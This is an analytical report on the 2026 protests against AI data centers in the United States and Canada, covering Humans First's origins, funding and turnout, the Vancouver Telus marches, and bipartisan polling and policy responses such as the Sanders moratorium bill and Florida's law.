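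Humans First went public in March with a left wing led by Alexander McCoy, who had helped organize events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, and a right wing led by Amy Kremer, a longtime conservative activist. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes a meeting that month in a Manhattan church, where close to 75 people of varied politics discussed AI. Some worried about creative work and others about electricity prices. In its main campaign at the time, the group asked politicians to refuse money from large AI companies and their investors.

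Reuters calls Kremer a co-founder of Humans First, and Plautz (2026), in *The right rises against data centers*, writes that she founded the group. Transformer reports that she became involved later, after staff at the Center for AI Safety asked other activists who could lead the conservative half and Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer, recommended her at the start of 2026. She helped launch the group but does not seem to have created it.

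Kremer became chair in April, when the group dropped its nonpartisan label and rebranded as conservative. She said that liberals and conservatives talk to their supporters differently and that formal ties between them make trust harder to build. According to Transformer, criticism from investors and Trump allies who had called the group a front for the left also played a large role. The group's left wing began forming a separate organization, and Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, quit.

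In May, Kremer led a letter from more than 60 Trump allies asking the president to have powerful AI systems vetted before release, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The next month, HumansFirst made data centers its main public campaign.

### Who paid for it

Humans First has publicly acknowledged only one source of funding, a loan from the Center for AI Safety. Jeremy Ornstein, one of its organizers, told NBC News in March that the group would repay the loan with donations from individuals. By August it had not repaid it, and Kremer would not tell Transformer how much the group had borrowed. The group did not answer a question about other funders.

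The center itself had received more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The foundation's backer, Dustin Moskovitz, co-founded Facebook and invested in the AI company Anthropic. Transformer discloses that its main funder is also Coefficient Giving. The grants predate Humans First by about two years, so they do not show how much of the foundation's money, if any, went into the protests.

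Critics cited these links in calling the group astroturf, a professional campaign posing as a grassroots one. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* said that before the rebrand, the group's Instagram account had consisted almost entirely of staff from organizations aligned with effective altruism. In *Fake MAGA?*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire, Berrien objected that the group was using a left-wing network to set up the protests.

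The critics are largely right about where the group came from, since people who work on AI safety set it up and lent it money, but the label fits the protests less well. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, residents were already fighting a data center planned by the company CoreWeave when one of them, Renee Spaziani, saw a Facebook ad for the national day. Transformer found no record that Humans First had paid for such ads, though the group had posted about the day on social media and invited local groups to sign up. The loan came from an American nonprofit, so it doesn't support the separate claims that foreign money was behind the wider movement.

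### Why Kremer invoked the Tea Party

Humans First announced the day of protest on June 18, with rallies planned in at least 13 places in Georgia, California, Texas, Florida and Virginia. Axios reported that Kremer, in the announcement, compared the anger over data centers to the start of the Tea Party, the conservative movement that rose in 2009 against what its members saw as excessive taxes and government overreach. She said the same "disconnect between the elites and the base" had caused both, and that Republicans in Washington were serving technology billionaires and ignoring their own voters.

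Kremer had organized some of the Tea Party's earliest protests and later chaired a group that ran its national bus tours. She then founded several organizations supporting Donald Trump and helped obtain the permit for the rally before the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. She did not take part in the attack. Her record made it hard for Republicans to dismiss her as an opponent of the president. Steinhauser said he had recommended her because she could get people to act.

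Kremer's comparison to the Tea Party fits the gap between Republican voters and their leaders fairly well. Trump favored rapid construction, while Republicans in Heatmap's August poll opposed local data centers by a wide margin. The comparison fits the protesters less well, because the Tea Party was a movement of the right. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* described echoes of both the Tea Party and Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement against banks and inequality, at the Kenilworth protest. Kremer herself told Reuters that the anger was nonpartisan.

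### What the organizers demanded

Organizers from the groups involved told Reuters that they wanted four things:

- an open process for deciding on data centers;
- protection for natural resources and environmental health;
- benefits for the community, such as well-paid union jobs;
- a way to hold developers accountable if they break their promises.

A developer could meet all four and still build. Humans First called itself "pro-innovation" on its campaign page and said it did not support a national moratorium. It defended the right of Americans to protect their own community and state, and it celebrated cases where local opponents had stopped projects.

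Kremer and some other organizers told Reuters that they did not support state moratoriums like New York's, which had taken effect that week. Yet a state that pauses construction is arguably using the right that the campaign page defends.

Some protesters wanted more than the national group did. In Kenilworth, both Democrats and Republicans told Transformer that they wanted data center development to stop.

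The campaign was also about AI itself. The page listed seven dangers of the technology, including mass surveillance, job loss, harm to children and "existential risk", meaning threats to humanity's survival. Kremer's June statement opposed the buildings and the "dangerous AI systems" inside them. None of the four demands reported by Reuters would make an AI model safer, so they cover only part of what the group wanted.

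Progressive groups borrowed some of this language. Indivisible's *National Day of Data Center Protests*, an event page for a local chapter of the progressive network, opposed the "unchecked and unwanted expansion of AI data centers", the same phrase Kremer had used in June. The chapter called for an end to corporate welfare and for federal action against AI that threatens security and liberty, demands that would also have fit in at a conservative rally.

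### How many protests there were

Published totals for July 18 range from 120 to 142, mainly because reporters took them at different times.

| When the figure applied | Source | Protests | States | In Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 18 | Axios | at least 13 | 5 | – |
| July 15 | Plautz | – | 37 | at least 18 |
| Before the protests | The New Republic | 120 | 37 | 18 |
| Early on July 18 | Volcovici and Baertlein | at least 125 | – | 16 |
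| After the protests | Reuters | 142 | 42 | 18 |

The figure of 120 probably dates from a few days before the protests, since Plautz also reported 37 states on July 15. The New Republic describes the 120 as construction projects, but the article it links to for the number is about 120 protests. As the day began, *US data center protests go national as backlash grows* (Volcovici and Baertlein, 2026) reported plans for at least 125 protests. An updated Reuters story later reported that opponents had held 142.

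The Texas figures fell from 18 to 16 and then returned to 18. Local hosts may have canceled and added events in the final days, or reporters may have used different lists.

Humans First supplied the June figure of 13. Reuters does not say who compiled the figures of 125 and 142, but local groups signed up through Humans First, so its list is the most likely source of both. Reporters attended only a few of the protests, and nobody seems to have checked the total of 142 site by site, so it is best read as the organizers' count.

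The protests took place in 42 states but were concentrated in a few. Texas had 18, Georgia 11, California 8, and Florida, Indiana and Pennsylvania 7 each. Those six states had 58 of the 142 protests, or about 41%. The other 36 averaged between two and three protests each.

### How many people came

HumansFirst spokesman Chris Barron had no national attendance figure on the day. Counts from five sites suggest that most of the crowds were small.

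| Site | People | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Imperial County, California | around 50 | a local organizer |
| Kenilworth, New Jersey | more than 30 | Transformer's reporter |
| Charles Town, West Virginia | 12–15 at the peak | a critic who attended |
| Atlanta, Georgia | about a dozen | a volunteer |
| Tyler, Texas | about a dozen | Reuters |

These five sites averaged about 24 people. If the other protests were similar, roughly 3,300 people took part nationwide. This estimate is very rough because it relies on only five sites, which were not chosen at random. A few large rallies would raise it considerably. By comparison, The Tyee counted nearly 1,000 people at a single march in Vancouver three weeks earlier.

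Local organizers told Reuters that attendance was lower than they had expected in some rural areas and in major cities such as Atlanta. Barron said the group was "thrilled with the turnout". The weather may have kept some people away. Temperatures in Imperial County passed 100 degrees Fahrenheit, while Kenilworth had wildfire smoke and flooded roads.

The Charles Town count comes from *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers*, Steidler's article for the Lexington Institute, a think tank. He found two activists there at the 10:30 start and left shortly after 11, so he may have missed people who came later. Steidler wants more data centers in neighboring Loudoun County, Virginia, and concluded that Humans First was "off to a slow start". His numbers are still close to those from Atlanta and Tyler, which came from a volunteer and a news agency.

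Low turnout is weak evidence of how many people oppose data centers. Most people who hold an opinion never attend a rally for it, and polls that summer found tens of millions of Americans opposed. The turnout does show that Humans First could not yet turn that opposition into crowds. The group's achievement was expanding from 13 planned rallies to more than 140 in a month, which required willing hosts in many towns.

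### Who came

Eva Cardona, 31, who organized the protest in Tyler, had never been an activist and called herself a "political nomad". News about unregulated AI had alarmed her, and she wanted to do more than post on Facebook. The dozen protesters in Atlanta had traveled from smaller Georgia towns where companies are building the largest data centers, so turnout in the city was low partly because the disputes are elsewhere. One of their signs said Georgia had never voted for the data centers. A young man in Fredericksburg, Virginia, had a sign about water.

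Ivan DelSol, a 54-year-old whom Reuters described as left-leaning, was one of the leaders of the protest in Imperial County, where a developer was suing for Colorado River water. He called using so much fresh water for AI "dystopian."

The Kenilworth protest was only loosely tied to the national group. Before the protest, some progressives emailed Spaziani that they were worried about Humans First's conservative politics. She considered herself neither left nor right and went ahead. She learned from a journalist on the day of the protest that Kremer had helped organize the January 6 rally. "My focus is on opposing the data center," she told Transformer. Most of the other protesters the reporter met knew little about Humans First beyond its name. They included Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties.

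Steidler saw a similar mix in Charles Town, where nearly all the protesters were older. One chanted "No GOP data centers" and another wore a T-shirt for a Democratic candidate. He took this as a sign that Humans First was not really conservative. But the group had said in June that anyone could join, and the local protests drew people who already opposed a data center or worried about AI, so the crowd's politics are weak evidence of the organizers'. Conservatives ran the national organization, and its new staff and advisers included several people who had worked for Trump's campaigns or in his first administration.

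### After July 18

The mixed crowds gave the group's critics more grounds for criticism. In August, conservative outlets were disowning the group, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). In response to complaints about liberals with anti-Trump signs, Barron said that Trump's own movement had grown by converting people into Republican voters. He was confident that the president would come to understand what his base wanted. A source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had access to the White House or influence there.

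Kremer kept lobbying Congress, meeting lawmakers as late as July 22, and the group planned to train local organizers. It also returned to the bus tour, a Tea Party method. Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, reported that the "AI Data Center Revolt" would cross important midterm states and cause trouble for Republican candidates caught between Trump and their voters. By then, Kremer was challenging the president's policy while serving as a Georgia member of the Republican National Committee, the party's governing body.

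The tour left Texas on September 12 and made its 29th stop on September 30 in Brigham City, Utah, about five weeks before the elections. The town is in Box Elder County, the site of Kevin O'Leary's project. Kylie Kremer, a senior adviser to the group, posed there with a cardboard cutout of O'Leary. She cited places where residents had sued or voted out officials, and said the tour was meant to give opponents hope.

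"We're not even anti-data center," she said, according to KSL's *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City*, and she asked for more local say in projects and more guardrails on AI. Paul Palandjian, the chief executive of O'Leary Digital, replied that his company agreed public opinion mattered, and said misinformation about the project had led to threats of violence against ranchers, landowners and county commissioners.

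## The Vancouver marches against a proposed data centre cluster

Three weeks before HumansFirst's day of protest in the United States, nearly 1,000 people marched to Vancouver City Hall against two AI data centers planned by the telecommunications company Telus and the developer Westbank. The project looked different from most that Americans were fighting. One site was an existing office building and the other was on top of a steam plant. Nearly all the electricity would be renewable, and Telus planned to heat homes with the waste heat. The protests grew anyway, and Telus pulled out in November.

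### What Telus and Westbank proposed

Telus announced a "Sovereign AI Factory" cluster of three sites in British Columbia on May 11, 2026. According to TELUS (2026), the cluster would start with 85 megawatts from BC Hydro, the province's public utility, and grow to more than 150 megawatts and 60,000 GPUs by 2032.

| Site | Plan | Opening | Expected power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamloops | Expand an existing Telus data center | Late 2026 | – |
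| 111 East 5th Avenue, Mount Pleasant | Convert an office building | End of 2026, growing through 2028 | 26 or 40 megawatts |
| 150 West Georgia Street, downtown | Build 10 stories over a steam plant | 2029 | Up to 100 megawatts |

Vancity Lookout gave the lower figure for Mount Pleasant. City of Vancouver staff gave the higher one in *CD-1 Rezoning* (2026), their report on Westbank's application. At 40 megawatts, the former office building would match the average American data center of 2025.

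The federal government was working with both companies under a program for large "sovereign" (Canadian-controlled) data centers. It had called for proposals in January and February (Government of Canada, 2026). Telus did not state any amount of public money in its announcement. At the launch, Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, acknowledged "financial risks when people are investing billions of dollars" (Tech Newsday, *Canada backs major TELUS AI data centre expansion in BC*, 2026).

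The Mount Pleasant building's industrial zoning did not allow data centers, so Westbank applied to rezone it. Staff recommended approval on the unusual condition that, before the rezoning took effect, Westbank show it could deliver the building's waste heat to the city's own heating utility. Westbank also had to pay for the equipment, and the rezoning could not go ahead if the city's engineering manager found no workable way to deliver the heat.

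Apart from the heat, the city expected little in return. Staff listed $0 in development levies and community contributions because Westbank said it would add no floor area. They also warned that turning the parking levels into data storage could make the building as much as 40% larger than the size Westbank had applied for. Exceeding that size would require another amendment and bring the standard charges.

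### The marches in May and June

Torin LaRocque, an 18-year-old university student, had never attended a protest before he and a friend put up posters for one in May. Their group became No AI Vancouver. On May 23, protesters marched from Waterfront Station down Granville Street to City Hall. LaRocque spoke there, as did BC Green Party leader Emily Lowan and Solomon Yi-Kieran, a city council candidate for the left-wing Coalition of Progressive Electors (COPE).

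Phan Nay (2026), in *Vancouver’s Growing Anti-AI Movement*, put the crowd at about 500. Daily Hive's *Huge protest against Vancouver AI data centres sparks response from Telus* (2026) gave an unattributed estimate of 750. Marchers carried signs against water use, corporate interests and "AI slop", according to CP24's *Hundreds march in opposition to AI data centres in Vancouver* (2026). Lowan called for a provincial moratorium until governments understood and regulated the risks.

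The second march, on June 27, went from the Vancouver Art Gallery over the Cambie Bridge to City Hall. Phan Nay put turnout at nearly 1,000, roughly double that of the first march five weeks earlier. The organizers billed Lowan and Yi-Kieran again, along with the COPE mayoral candidate Stephanie Allen and Eddy Pedreira, a digital artist and union representative. LaRocque's group wanted construction halted until people better understood the long-term local, environmental, electrical and financial effects.

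The group also objected to AI itself, accusing AI developers in a statement before the march of stealing copyrighted work and harming artists, writers and filmmakers. This accusation carried particular weight in Vancouver because the city has large creative industries. Daily Hive's *Protest march to stop Vancouver AI data centres to impact weekend traffic* (2026) reported that the group's petition had nearly 14,000 signatures by then.

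Residents could comment before the marches, though few seem to have noticed. The city mailed about 2,900 notices in January and held a two-week question period, which drew three submissions. The online comment form was open from December to May, and 275 of the 289 people who used it (95%) were opposed. Neither this figure nor the petition measures opinion in Vancouver as a whole, because people with strong objections are the most likely to fill in a form or sign a petition. The low number of submissions during the question period supports residents' complaint that they could learn little about the project from the name of its zoning category, "Bulk Data Storage".

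### Rationing public hydropower

British Columbia's electricity comes largely from public dams, so who gets it is a political decision. BC Hydro must by law serve any customer who meets its conditions, and it used to handle large requests in the order they arrived. Energy Minister Adrian Dix said serving everyone this way without a plan was "just chaos". Charlotte Mitha, BC Hydro's chief executive, said requests could easily overwhelm the utility, according to The Energy Mag's *British Columbia Opens 400MW Power Competition for AI Data Center Projects* (2026).

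Since November 2025, a provincial law known as Bill 31 has required AI and data center projects to compete for a fixed amount of power, while mines, sawmills, factories and gas export plants do not have to. BNN Bloomberg's *British Columbia proposes new power rules for AI data centres* (2025) gives the amounts as 300 megawatts for AI and 100 for other data centers every two years. The law firm BLG (2026) explains that no project can get more than 145 megawatts. Dix compared the full 400 megawatts to about 35% of the output of Site C, a large hydroelectric dam.

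BC Hydro judges bids on price and on their economic, community, environmental and data sovereignty benefits. It opened the first competition on January 30, 2026, and expected to notify the winners in September (Government of British Columbia, 2026). It expected to hold the next one in early 2028 (BC Hydro, 2026).

Telus said in May, four months before that notification date, that it had secured 85 megawatts. It therefore probably got the power through the old queue, which remained open to projects that had signed a study agreement or paid a design deposit. If so, BC Hydro never had to compare Telus's first 85 megawatts with rival bids. Telus would have needed at least 65 more megawatts to complete the cluster.

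When residents worried about the grid and their bills, city staff referred them to BC Hydro, which said it was phasing in large new loads to protect reliability and affordability. Unlike the American companies' Ratepayer Protection Pledge, the province's limit is enforceable, but it only slows the growth in demand. Even if the supply is renewable, power used by a data center is not available to replace gas in homes or factories.

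### Water and waste heat

Metro Vancouver was under Stage 2 water restrictions in May and Stage 3 by late June. Telus promised a closed-loop cooling system that would use 90% less water than a traditional data center, partly by reusing water from the neighboring BC Place stadium. It also promised to use 80% less energy for cooling. People soon confused the two figures. CP24 reported an 80% cut in water use, while LaRocque thought Telus had promised to use 90% less energy. Because cooling is only part of a data center's electricity use, cutting cooling energy by 80% would typically reduce the total by about a third.

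LaRocque estimated that the cluster would use more than 1,400 liters of water a day if each GPU answered one prompt. Telus told Daily Hive that the 90% reduction would save about 300 million liters a year. That implies the cluster would still use about 33 million liters a year, or 91,000 a day, some 65 times LaRocque's estimate. This is about 3% of the river water that the Imperial County developer wanted. It is unlikely to strain a large city's supply over a year, though residents who had been told to stop watering their lawns could reasonably ask how much of the demand would fall in summer.

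Premier David Eby called the effect on water a concern and said rules were in place for future data centers, according to BTW Media's *Hundreds march against Telus AI data centres in Vancouver*. City staff pointed to a building bylaw that requires recirculating cooling water, which reduces water use but can still allow evaporation.

Telus said the recovered heat could warm the equivalent of 150,000 homes. If the two Vancouver sites ran at a combined 140 megawatts all year, each home would get about 8,200 kilowatt-hours of heat, a plausible amount for an apartment. The claim is therefore possible in theory, but only if the heating networks can use nearly all the heat, even in summer.

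Buildings on the network probably can't use all the heat in summer, when they need little beyond hot water. The city requires Westbank to send waste heat to the Neighbourhood Energy Utility (NEU) first, but only "when the NEU network is able to accept such waste heat". The rest would go outdoors. Cheryl Cameron, who lives two blocks from the Mount Pleasant site, told Vancity Lookout that many of her neighbors have no air conditioning and rely on open windows. At full load, the data centre there would give off as much heat as roughly 27,000 portable heaters. How much of that people would feel in the street depends on the wind and the rooftop equipment.

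### Land and housing

Many of the people who wrote to the city wanted housing or community space in Mount Pleasant instead. City staff replied that the site was protected industrial land, where city policy does not support housing. Westbank earlier planned to keep the existing offices and add three more office floors, so the data center would displace workplaces rather than apartments.

The complaint about housing fits the downtown site better, because the plan there still included homes only months before the marches. Daily Hive's *Telus to build massive AI data centres at two Westbank properties* (2026) reports that the city approved a 17-story office building there in 2020, but demand for offices fell after the pandemic. Westbank then proposed homes and a hotel above a smaller data center, before switching in early 2026 to a building entirely for AI.

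Councillor Sean Orr, a COPE member who joined both marches, asked whether data centers were the best use of scarce land. Telus promised more than 1,000 construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones across the three sites, along with $9 billion in economic value. Mayor Ken Sim argued that some new AI applications need computers close to their users, which would justify building in a city. That argument applies to inference, but training, which Telus also planned to offer, can usually happen far from users.

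### Would the data stay under Canadian control?

Telus mainly argued that Canadian companies, researchers and governments could use powerful AI computers without sending their data abroad. It said its first such site, in Rimouski, Quebec, had sold out. Some residents agreed with Telus. One supporter wrote to the City of Vancouver that Canadians badly needed to own the place where their data is stored.

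That control depends on who operates a data center as well as where it is. Under a 2018 US law, the CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data that American companies hold in other countries. A Canadian-operated data center in Vancouver therefore offers more protection than an American-operated one. Telus would still have depended on the American company Nvidia for its chips, although buying them does not give Nvidia the data.

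Orr and Lowan doubted that Telus could deliver data sovereignty. Other residents worried about which organizations the data centers would serve, and staff answered that the city had no policy on businesses with contentious clients. The rezoning would not restrict whose data the building held, so any guarantee would have to come from the federal agreement or BC Hydro's terms. Companies have a reason to promise sovereignty because it helps them win electricity in BC Hydro's competition.

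### Disputes elsewhere in Canada

By the Council of Canadians' count, Canada had five operating data centers above 50 megawatts in June 2026 and at least 96 in development. Planned capacity could reach 20 gigawatts, according to a government document described in The Canadian Press' *Data centre capacity could soar to 20 GW in planned projects* (2026). The Telus cluster would account for less than 1% of that capacity.

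The dispute in Olds, Alberta, was a more conventional fight over a huge industrial project. Kayla Piccinin, who lives about 130 meters from the site, told Vancity Lookout that she was "not necessarily anti-AI" but did not want the plants near homes. The developer, Synapse, also wants to burn gas for power there. Opponents of Bell's proposal outside Regina raised treaty obligations to Indigenous peoples as well as water, noise and power costs.

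Protests in Hamilton, Ontario, were closer in size to Vancouver's. Hundreds of people gathered at City Hall in early June to oppose a data center on 188 acres of former steelmaking land (Heslop, 2026, *Hundreds gather at Hamilton City Hall to protest AI data centre*). Organizers there built a website that tracks local candidates' positions, and a dozen cities now use it for their own campaigns, according to The Breach's *Inside the rising country-wide movement against AI data centres*.

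The Vancouver dispute was unusual for its dense setting, its heat plan and the prominence of artists in the campaign. The protesters' complaints about water, noise and late information were common elsewhere. Anne Pasek, who studies data centers and climate politics at Trent University, attributed the protests to a "country-wide democratic gap", in which communities lack the information and time to weigh a proposal.

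The protests continued into the fall. On November 7, hundreds of people demonstrated across Nova Scotia against an AI data center planned for Cape Breton (Wright and Heudes, 2026, *Protests against Nova Scotia’s proposed AI data centre held across the province*). Later that month, New Brunswick introduced a five-point test for data centers, including those already under review, and planned to take more control over electricity deals (Kervin, 2026, *New Brunswick to put proposed data centres through five-point test*).

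### What happened to the Vancouver plan

The law did not require a public hearing on the Mount Pleasant rezoning, because the project fit the city's development plan. Staff recommended one anyway because so many people had written in. The city scheduled the hearing for July 23, then postponed it until at least the fall after another wave of public input (Phan Nay, 2026, *‘We Want a Role’*).

In a motion for the July 15 council committee meeting, *Addressing the Risks of Digital Infrastructure* (Maloney, 2026), Councillor Lucy Maloney asked staff to design an independent assessment of each data center's water use, emissions, noise, heat and jobs. She also asked for options for yearly public reporting and for securing more public benefit. The Martlet, a student newspaper, wrote that the motion "would have" directed staff to do this, which suggests that it did not pass.

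Telus confirmed in mid-November that it was leaving both Vancouver projects. *Telus pulls out of two planned Vancouver AI data centres* (Galea and Castaldo, 2026) reports that the decision followed heavy local opposition and changes in the company's AI investment strategy. Either could have led Telus to withdraw, so the decision is only partial evidence that the marches worked. Telus and the federal government had not yet agreed on the terms of their memorandum.

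Westbank said it would continue with an unnamed new partner. If council approves the rezoning as staff recommended, the heat condition will apply no matter who operates the building. Telus's promises on water and Canadian control would not bind a new operator, and Canadian control now depends largely on who the new partner is.

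## How left and right came to oppose data centers together

The politicians who joined the Vancouver marches came from the Green Party and the left. In the United States, Republicans and some of President Trump's best-known allies also opposed data centers, though they often had different reasons and wanted different remedies.

### Opposition by party and age

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents opposed new data centers in their area. The table compares the two parties in five polls. Gallup's totals by party come from *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (Teirstein and Yoder, 2026). Politico's totals, which group people by their 2024 vote, come from the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* (2026).

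| Poll (2026) | Democrats opposed | Republicans opposed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | 75% | 63% | 12 |
| Change Research, April, local area | 73–76% | 53–55% | about 20 |
| Rasmussen Reports, June | 55% | 44% | 11 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Politico, July, within three miles | 53% (Harris voters) | 33% (Trump voters) | 20 |

Democrats were more opposed than Republicans in every poll, but the polls differ on whether most Republicans were opposed. In Rasmussen's poll, 48% of Republicans said they would support a data center in their community, slightly more than said they would oppose one. *Polarized America united around one issue* (Weissert and Bryan, 2026) reports a July Fox News poll in which 60% of Republicans and 53% of MAGA voters were opposed.

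Democrats also felt more strongly. Gallup found that 56% of Democrats, 48% of independents and 39% of Republicans strongly opposed data centers. About three-quarters of Democratic opponents were strongly opposed, compared with about three-fifths of Republican opponents.

In Change Research's April survey, 47–52% of Republicans supported building data centers somewhere in the United States, compared with 23–24% of Democrats. A majority of Republicans still opposed one in their local area, so their opposition looks more like NIMBYism, while many Democrats objected to data centers wherever they were built.

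Conservative Republicans were more likely than moderate Republicans to oppose a local data center, by 53% to 44%, in a survey cited by Teirstein and Yoder. Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's climate communication program, told them he wasn't sure he had ever seen conservative Republicans closer to liberal Democrats than moderate Republicans were.

Annenberg found the most opposition among adults under 30, at 70%, compared with 57% among those 65 and older. If each group made up about a fifth of the sample, the margin of error on that 13-point difference is about 11 points, so the true gap could be small. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute also found intense opposition among young adults in June, but Gallup had found no meaningful age difference in March. In a December 2025 survey for Caltech, younger voters were more favorable toward AI than older voters (Clark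 and Halsey, 2026, *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*). Young people may have turned against data centers especially fast in the spring, but surveys with different methods cannot establish that.

### The same words in both parties

University of Virginia researchers asked people to explain their opinions in their own words. Opponents in both parties used "water" and "power" far more often than any other terms on the institute's list. Both groups also mentioned the environment, but Democrats did so much more often.

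When opponents talk about water, a farmer may be worried about irrigation rights and an environmentalist about a river. In a report quoted by Teirstein and Yoder, Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local disputes, found that Republican officials often raised tax breaks and strain on the grid, while Democrats tended to focus on environmental effects. Still, the shared vocabulary helped people work together locally. Weissert and Bryan describe a meeting in Murdock, Nebraska, population about 275, where conservative farmers and the state Sierra Club filled the firehouse to argue for slower development.

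### Sanders and the national pause

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent on the left, announced a bill for a national moratorium with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on March 25, 2026. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a release from his office, he objected to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" reshape the economy, democracy and humanity's future. The bill would halt AI data centers until national safeguards ensured that:

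- AI products are safe and effective;
- workers share in the economic gains;
- AI does not raise utility prices, harm communities or destroy the environment.

Only the last condition is mainly about the buildings. The bill uses construction to control AI, because companies need more computing power to train and run larger models. It would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, which would make it harder for companies to move the work abroad.

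Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine Democratic co-sponsors. It would halt new data centers and expansions of existing ones until Congress passed comprehensive legislation. Owners would also have to report their financing, water and energy use, and workers' pay.

The two offices described the danger of AI slightly differently. Sanders's summary of the bill included threats to "the future of humanity". *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, has "long-term economic and social stability" in place of that phrase, although her own statement still mentioned "existential harm".

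### Environmental and consumer groups

Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, had already organized a letter in December 2025 asking Congress for a national pause on data centers, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025). The group's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) announced another letter, sent in June 2026, whose signers included Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, Americans for Financial Reform and Good Jobs First.

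These groups were concerned primarily with the data centers themselves. Their letter began with fossil fuel pollution, water and electricity prices, then added job losses and economic concentration as further harms from AI. They also wanted to stop data centers for cryptocurrency, which a law aimed only at AI might not cover. MediaJustice, a member of the coalition behind the campaign, said developers disproportionately target low-income, rural and minority communities.

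Kerwin Olson of the Citizens Action Coalition of Indiana said lawmakers needed time to put "Main St" ahead of Wall Street. Emily Wurth, Food & Water Watch's organizing director, said a pause would let people consider whether the industry could operate responsibly at all.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued for federal action in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, saying that a developer who meets resistance can move to a neighboring district with weaker rules. It cited a project that moved across the state line after opposition in Memphis. The institute also noted that bills can rise across a utility's whole territory.

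### Bannon and the populist right

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, publicly backed the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposal, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026), which summarized a Wall Street Journal report. He also rallied opposition to the administration's AI strategy because it would stop states from writing their own AI rules. He said that without the right AI policy, "none of that other stuff is going to matter".

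Bannon and other Trump allies signed the letter that Amy Kremer of HumansFirst led in May. The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* describes the letter as a plea to slow data center construction. But the passage the article quotes is about vetting AI models, so the letter is better evidence of Bannon's fears about AI than of his views on data centers.

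Other conservatives complained more about the local effects. The commentator Tucker Carlson objected on a podcast to being told that he could not have electricity or water "because the machines need it". Chuck Gray, Wyoming's Republican secretary of state and a candidate for the US House, promised to halt data center construction and said in an ad that Silicon Valley could build its "liberal empire" elsewhere. Sanders also attacked the industry's leaders, but as oligarchs rather than liberals.

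Sanders said in an interview that "many of the right-wing people have the same concerns that I have". According to The Jerusalem Post, those concerns were power and water use, job losses, surveillance and distrust of technology companies. On September 15, the Pro-Human Assembly brought him and Bannon together in Washington. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (Javaid, 2026) reported that the organizers wanted Congress to act faster on AI. The two men's policy proposals were still far apart, according to *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026).

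### DeSantis and local control

Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also opposed the Trump administration's effort to limit state AI laws. In January, *DeSantis Amplifies Warning on ‘Real Perils’ of AI, Data Centers* (Cancel, 2026) reported that he wanted Florida to require parental consent before minors could use chatbots and to restrict the sale of personal data. His data center plan relied on state and local powers instead of a national pause.

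On May 7, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis signed a law that he said would let local governments "maintain the authority to reject data center development in their communities", according to Florida Public Power's *Governor Ron DeSantis Signs Law to Protect Floridians from Subsidizing Data Centers*. The law leaves local planning powers in place and requires state regulators to set rates that make large users pay their own costs. It also creates a separate water permit for large data centers and lets officials require them to use some reclaimed water.

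The Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 484 — Data Centers* describes a smaller change to secrecy rules. Florida lets economic development agencies keep a company's plans out of public records for 12 months, with a possible 12-month extension. The new law ends the extension for data centers, but residents may still have to wait a year to learn about a project.

Florida's data center bill, which addressed utility bills and water, passed the state Senate 31–6 and the House 92–16. But the other half of DeSantis's plan, which would have protected consumers from harms caused by AI, failed to win full legislative support (Turner, 2026, *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers*). House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, agreed with Trump that the federal government should handle AI, the Miami Herald (2026) reported.

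### Where the remedies conflict

If a developer paid for all its own power, used reclaimed water and won local approval after full public hearings, DeSantis's law would probably let the project go ahead. The Sanders bill would still block it until Congress had also acted on AI safety and workers' share of the gains. Many local opponents would be closer to DeSantis on this point. Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a Republican running for a county commission seat in New Mexico, complained that residents had too little information about a $165 billion project there and already had to cut their water use.

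ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) shows a similar division among voters. ARI, which campaigns for AI regulation, reported that 71% wanted stronger rules or limits on construction. This total combines the 42% who saw benefits but wanted disclosure and protection for residents with the 29% who thought communities should limit construction because the costs outweighed the benefits. Only 14% simply wanted communities to support data centers.

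Support for a moratorium can also depend on what companies offer. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reported in October that commitments to cover electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage weakened support for statewide pauses. Some supporters of a pause therefore seem to want better terms, though others would object to AI regardless.

In its June poll, Rasmussen asked voters whether Congress should regulate data center construction nationally or whether the issue "should be left to state and local governments". Voters preferred state and local control by 51% to 37%, with 12% unsure. Half of liberals wanted national regulation, while 56% of conservatives and 55% of moderates preferred state and local control. The poll did not offer a combination of the two, such as national limits on water use and a local vote on each site.

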